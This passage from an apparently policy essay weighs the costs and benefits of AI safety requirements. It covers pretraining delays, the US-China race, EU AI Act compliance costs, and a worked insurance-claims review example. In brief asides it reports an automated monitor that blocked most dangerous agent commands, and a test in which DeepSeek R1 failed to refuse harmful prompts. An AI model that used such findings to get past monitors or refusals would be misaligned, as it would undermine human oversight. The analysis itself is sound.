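By November the gap appeared to be growing. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months, partly because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips in other Asian countries.

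### What six weeks of delay changes

Anthropic's decision to start pretraining its next model six weeks late apparently delays research very little. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving training methods and building on existing models, so the postponed run can start from a better position. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. Amodei also expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei was describing the delay to Anthropic's work, while Lifland was describing the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

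The AI Futures Project has used its model to compare this with other ways of slowing down.

| Measure | What it delays | Median or rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
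| New models wait 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Companies may use at most 15% of computing power for capability research | Rapid AI-driven progress in AI | 1 year |

The last estimate comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A 14-day wait causes more delay than a six-week postponement because it applies to every new model, and each model would otherwise have helped build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and got similar results. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

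These figures all come from one forecasting group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland describes the results for the 60-to-90-day wait as highly uncertain, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of days, because a rule that limits research itself should delay progress far more than one that postpones a single step, however fast AI research turns out to be.

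### What the delay costs one company

A requirement that delays the field by a few days can delay the company that has to wait by much more. If Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI and its next model comes out six weeks late, it loses half its lead, even if the world's most advanced model arrives almost on time because OpenAI built it.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit on the lost sales. If all of the third quarter's 45% growth depended on new models, and a six-week delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower until the company caught up. On that quarter's $16.8 billion in sales, that is about $2.7 billion. The real figure is probably much smaller, because Anthropic would keep selling and improving its existing models. Some of the lost sales would go to rivals, so Anthropic's loss would overstate the cost to the American economy.

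Reassigning staff may also slow Anthropic's capability research for longer than the six-week delay. Mathur reports that the company has already moved dozens of employees to safety and security work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

A measure can hurt a company while helping its country. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7%, or about $1 billion a quarter at the same level of sales. Yet those measures should lengthen the American lead.

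ChinaTalk argues that customers who can't get a new American model wouldn't necessarily switch to a Chinese one. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although their models are only about six months behind. Most of these companies let people download their best models for free, which makes it hard to earn money from being close to the frontier.

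### Warnings of lost leadership

Others argue that even a short delay is too risky when the lead is short. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so every month counts. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

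These warnings grew louder on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, 37 days after Fable 5. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, called Kimi genuinely capable, and some observers took it as evidence that Chinese companies were no longer merely copying. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* reports that American technology shares came under pressure, but that Kimi K3 still fell short of the best American systems.

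A leaderboard on a single day is a poor measure of the American lead over China, which looks smallest just after a Chinese model launches and grows again with the next American release. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting scores on a broad index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of that gap arose because the index had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. But a gap remained, although an executive had told NDTV in July that there would soon be none.

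A better argument for urgency is that AI may soon speed up its own development. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers are securing gains from American models just as AI nears this point. If a lead of a few months would then grow by itself, losing it beforehand could matter a great deal. But faster development is also a reason for caution, because the leader would reach the most dangerous systems with the least time to test them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

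Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. This seriously weakens the argument for getting further ahead first. Before the next Chinese launch, a government that wants to use its lead for safety should state how many months of lead it needs to keep and how it will measure them. If its public lead were seven months and its minimum were four, it could use three months for safety if rivals copied none of its measures, or six if rivals lost half as much time as it did.

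### The cost of European rules

Companies also lose time and money to rules unrelated to a race. The best-known estimates of these losses under the EU AI Act date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, and cover high-risk systems rather than frontier models.

The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical system that took €170,000 to develop. Verification, where needed, would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9% of the development cost. The study behind the proposal gave a higher figure, about €29,000 or 17%, for a developer that was not already doing any of the required work.

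The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, used the study to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, objected that the 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps a tenth of all AI systems, and only to companies starting from nothing. Their objection to the €31 billion total is convincing, but small companies still have reason to worry. The study estimated that setting up a quality-management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A company with 50 high-risk systems would pay about €4,000 to €7,000 for each, while a start-up with only one would pay the full amount, which is more than the system cost to develop.

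Nobody can yet check these forecasts against what companies actually spend to meet the high-risk rules, because the EU has postponed them.

Late launches are easier to observe, but people often blame the wrong law for them.

| Product | Delay in the EU after its American launch | Law mainly at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Almost 4 months | Privacy |
| Meta AI, built into Facebook and Instagram | About 11 months | Privacy |
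| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About 5 months | Competition |

Ireland's data-protection regulator had raised concerns about Bard and asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. Apple's case is unusually clear because European Mac users could try Apple Intelligence in October 2024, while European iPhone users had to wait until the following spring. The AI features and the privacy law were the same on both devices, but the competition rules covered the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's.

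All three products reached Europe by spring 2025, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August. Companies may have hesitated because they expected the Act, but it would then be odd for them to launch just before those duties applied. These cases are therefore evidence that European regulation can delay AI products by months, but very little evidence of how far AI safety rules set developers back.

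### Whether safety wins business

The last step of the method can also produce a gain, if safeguards attract staff, investors or customers. The evidence is best for staff. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, if rivals do change their behaviour, they must believe the practice affects recruitment.

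Investors at least tolerate the cost of safety measures. In November 2026, less than a month after warning them about this cost in its filing, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News describes as the largest stock-market launch in history. But Anthropic's sales were also growing fast, so nobody can tell how much investors would have paid for the same growth with fewer safeguards.

The case is weakest for customers. Amodei says only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with them. According to Dagens PS, many Western companies choose Chinese models because they cost less and can run on the buyer's own computers. They do so even though AISI warns that downloadable models with advanced hacking skills could help attackers. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025. Later that week, researchers at Cisco reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had failed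 to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Most people who downloaded the app had probably never asked how well it would refuse such requests, and when a model fails to refuse, the harm usually falls on someone other than the user.

Buyers have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect them directly. A bank may well pay extra for an agent that doesn't send payments to thieves, because the bank would lose its own money, but it gains almost nothing from a filter that stops strangers from designing a pathogen.

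Developers seem to expect little reward for that second kind of safeguard. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have had less need for that change if it had expected customers to leave such a competitor.

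## Setting the requirements together

Someone who imposes several requirements at once can't simply add up their separate benefits. Two requirements may prevent some of the same errors, so the second adds less than it would alone. Some requirements achieve little unless another is already in place.

### How requirements replace or support one another

A company can use a barely tested system if people closely check what it does. For example, a pharmacy could let a barely tested chatbot draft replies to customers, as long as a pharmacist reads each one before it goes out. As tests show which questions the chatbot answers reliably, the pharmacist can stop reading its replies to those questions.

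In the US, some software that advises doctors similarly avoids review as a medical device if doctors can independently check the basis for its recommendations, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) by the FDA, which regulates medical devices. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from this exemption because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure can avoid the review, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

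The kind of understanding also matters. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. For example, finding a way through a maze is slow, but if the AI highlights its path, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed this kind of checking, and in all five, people working with AI did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's advice also worked without the explanation. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, so the real division may be less clear-cut.

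Consistent with their argument, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) later found that explanations did not make expert dermatologists more accurate than the AI's advice alone. A buyer who wants to help claims reviewers should therefore ask for the policy clause and invoice line that conflict, rather than a list of factors that influenced the model.

Strong safeguards of one kind rarely make the others unnecessary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that safeguards are complementary layers because each covers different failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that thorough testing of agents is too expensive for most organisations that use them, so someone has to supervise the agents while they work. These are good reasons to keep both testing and review, but an organisation can still do less of one when it does more of the other.

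Extra safeguards help only if they fail in different cases. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% still get through, and the second safeguard adds overhead but no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers often prioritize safeguards that fail differently from existing ones, even if the new ones fail more frequently.

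### An insurance example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system decides 10,000 insurance claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer costs $40 an hour, takes three minutes per claim, corrects 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct decisions. Each error costs $500, whether the system or the reviewer makes it.

Reviewing every claim takes 500 hours and costs $20,000 a day. The reviewers correct 120 errors, which saves $60,000, but create 49 new ones, which cost $24,500. The insurer gains $15,500 a day.

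Reviewing only the riskiest claims produces a larger gain. Suppose a risk score can identify a tenth of the claims that together contain half of the errors. Reviewing only those 1,000 claims costs $2,000, saves $30,000 and creates $2,250 worth of new errors, for a gain of $25,750. With these figures, a review is worthwhile only if the claim has more than about a 1.5% chance of being wrong. The chance is 10% in the riskiest tenth and 1.1% in the rest.

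The table compares the daily costs of the main options. It leaves out the cost of delaying the system for more tests.

| Arrangement | Errors, including reviewers' | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Review of every claim | $64,500 | $20,000 | $84,500 |
| Review of the riskiest tenth | $72,250 | $2,000 | $74,250 |
| Interpretable model, riskiest tenth, 60% of errors caught | $89,700 | $2,000 | $91,700 |
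| Interpretable model, riskiest tenth, 88% caught | $72,200 | $2,000 | $74,200 |
| 30 more days of testing, no review | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| 30 more days of testing, riskiest tenth | $54,800 | $2,000 | $56,800 |

The interpretable model gets 2.5% of claims wrong, and the extra errors cost $25,000 a day before review. If the riskiest tenth of claims again contains half of the errors, switching to this model saves money only if reviewers catch about 88% of the errors they see, up from 60%. The earlier experiments with explanations found no gain close to 28 points. The insurer should test its reviewers with the new model before accepting the lower accuracy.

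Thirty more days of testing that removed a quarter of the original errors would save $25,000 a day if nobody reviewed the claims. If the system is worth $200,000 a day, the delay costs $6 million, which takes 240 days of use to recover. If reviewers already check the riskiest tenth of claims, the same testing saves only about $17,400 a day, because they would have corrected some of those errors anyway, and recovering the cost takes 344 days. An insurer that expects to replace the model after six months would lose money by waiting.

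Reviewing the riskiest tenth is also the safer choice if the assumptions are wrong. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing that tenth would still gain about $21,000 a day, while reviewing everything would lose about $31,000. Reviewing everything would also lose money if reviewers overturned more than 0.8% of correct decisions, while reviewing the riskiest tenth would lose money only above about 6%.

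Some reviewers exceed even that rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. If claims reviewers overturned decisions at those rates, reviewing the riskiest tenth would lose $25,000 a day. But lesson quality is more a matter of opinion than most insurance claims are, and the experts rarely changed their own ratings in response.

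### Rare disasters and harm to outsiders

An average cost of $500 per error leaves out rare disasters. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the claims outside the riskiest tenth leads to a loss of $1 million, for example because a patient goes without an urgent operation. Those 9,000 claims then add $90,000 a day in expected harm. Reviewing them lost $10,250 a day before we counted these disasters, but it saves money overall if reviewers catch more than about 11% of them.

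*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so checking a very accurate system can become more expensive. The number of errors can also rise despite better accuracy if there are many more cases. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, the agency makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals.

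The possibility of a hidden flaw can justify the longer tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would cost $100 million, such as refusing every claim for a particular emergency drug. If the 30 days of testing had a 60% chance of finding it, the testing would avoid $6 million in expected harm. That alone covers the cost of the delay under the earlier stopping rule for tests.

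The risk of the same flaw can justify using the interpretable model. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors, that model costs about $17,400 a day more than the black box, or $6.4 million a year. If experts who read it had a 70% chance of finding the flaw, they would avoid $7 million in expected harm. But after 30 days of testing without finding the flaw, the chance that it exists is only about 4%, and reading the model would avoid only about $3 million in expected harm. An insurer that has already done the tests should keep the more accurate black box, unless the possible loss is much larger than $100 million.

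The insurer's own calculation also goes wrong when other people bear the harm. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple algorithm had flagged treatments that did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Many states require a doctor to review such refusals, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

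Suppose every error in the insurance example is a wrongful refusal, and the insurer bears the $500 cost only when a patient appeals. If 5% appeal, the average error costs the insurer $25. Reviewing the riskiest tenth then saves it $1,500 a day but costs $2,000, so the insurer would choose not to review at all, even though patients and the insurer together would still gain $25,750. The extra testing would save the insurer $1,250 a day, so recovering its cost would take 13 years. A regulator has to count the harm to patients, but also what they lose by waiting longer for a better system.

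### Ways to lower the cost

**Requirements should scale with risk.** In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the AI scored 10 out of 10 for risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Several American states apply a similar principle to health insurance. Since July 2026, Iowa has let AI do the initial review of treatment requests, but a qualified person must make any refusal based on medical need, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

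The drawback is that errors outside the high-risk group get less attention. In the insurance example, nobody looks at half of them. A light check of the remaining cases can help. When Lijo let an AI reviewer look up only some of the nine figures in each faulty brief, it caught 32% of the briefs with one lookup and 48% with three. Regulators also need time to define what counts as high risk and what those systems must do. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly to let companies see the technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

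**Testing before the model is finished reduces delay.** If 20 of the insurer's 30 days of testing took place during training, the delay would cost $2 million instead of $6 million. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*, reports that CAISI, which tests models for the American government, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, which helps it measure dangerous abilities but doesn't show how well the finished product resists misuse. The final version therefore still needs a shorter test.

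**Developers can release a system in stages.** Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan before it became the default, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. Customers got some of the benefit early, while the company could study how people used the mode.

However, a small first group may not run into rare failures. If the insurer sent 1% of its claims through the new system for 30 days, it would see only 3,000 decisions. Even if all of them were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The first customers also bear more of the risk, so they should know they are part of a trial.

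**The first review should be automated.** In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the hired testers missed most of them. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. For this kind of command, asking a person about every action as well adds a lot of work and very little safety. The task was artificial, but the difference between the check and the testers was very large.

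A study of SNAP, the American food aid scheme, suggests a similar saving in office work. From October 2027, states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to fund part of the benefits themselves. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used official records to simulate ways of finding errors before payment. Sending reviewers to the riskiest cases typically cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with an AI system that flagged specific discrepancies.

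The size of this saving depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on real cases. Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the files. He also assumed checking a flag would take five minutes, half as long as an ordinary check of one part of a case, and would correct a real error 80% of the time instead of 50%. The AI could not detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file would not show it. The AI alone brought 19 of the 27 states and districts with high error rates below the penalty threshold, compared with 26 for the combination.

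More AI reviewers may not find the errors that the first one misses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), AI models' errors become more alike as the models improve. An organisation should therefore have people check a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's opinion.

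**Authorities can shorten testing by accepting each other's results.** If three countries each require 20 days of testing, one after another, a developer waits 60 days, but only 20 if the other two accept the first country's results. Governments have started preparing for this. In July 2026 a network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, completed its first common guidance on testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October Britain and Canada agreed to work together on technical standards and explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Neither step yet obliges a country to accept another's results.

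A country that relies on foreign tests can lose them through a decision it doesn't control. The US government had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Any country that had planned to use AISI's results instead of running its own tests would have had no results for models withheld in the meantime. It would also have missed any danger the British testers overlooked.

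**One rule should apply to all rivals.** The EU's AI Act covers every company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, so a careful company doesn't lose EU customers to a rival exempt from the rules. American health insurance has no such common rule. State AI laws differ and generally don't apply to employers that insure their own workers, and these employers cover most Americans with job-based insurance, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

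A weak or late common rule, however, leaves everyone less protected. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with a national standard. KFF, a health-policy research group, warns that this could cancel state protections for patients. The EU's postponement applies to every company with a high-risk system. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting a common minimum and letting states or buyers ask for more.

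### A checklist for a proposed requirement

A requirement can impose a cost without improving safety if companies can comply in name only. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen on AI in health insurance require a person to sign off on the AI's decisions but don't say what that means. An Oklahoma bill would require a qualified person to review each decision but would not require independent judgement, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*.

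The following questions can help a regulator or buyer find such problems before adopting a requirement.

| Question | Sign of cost without added safety |
|---|---|
| Which failure should it prevent? | Nobody can describe a case that it would have stopped |
| What does it add to existing safeguards? | It misses the same errors as a check already in place |
| Can people do the work in the time available? | Reviews take less time than reading the case |
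| Does the effort go where the risk is? | Harmless and dangerous actions get the same check |
| What happens after a bad result? | Nobody has the power to delay, change or stop the system |
| How will anyone know whether it works? | The organisation counts completed reviews, but not errors corrected and created |
| Who pays, and who bears the harm? | The company sets its own standard while outsiders bear most of the harm |
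| When will someone reconsider it? | It stays the same after the model or its use has changed |

Any one of these signs is usually a reason to rewrite the requirement rather than abandon it. Oklahoma's lawmakers could require reviewers to record the evidence for each refusal, and let the state's insurance commissioner plant known errors among the claims. If reviewers still missed most of the errors, the state could drop the routine sign-off and spend the money on faster appeals.
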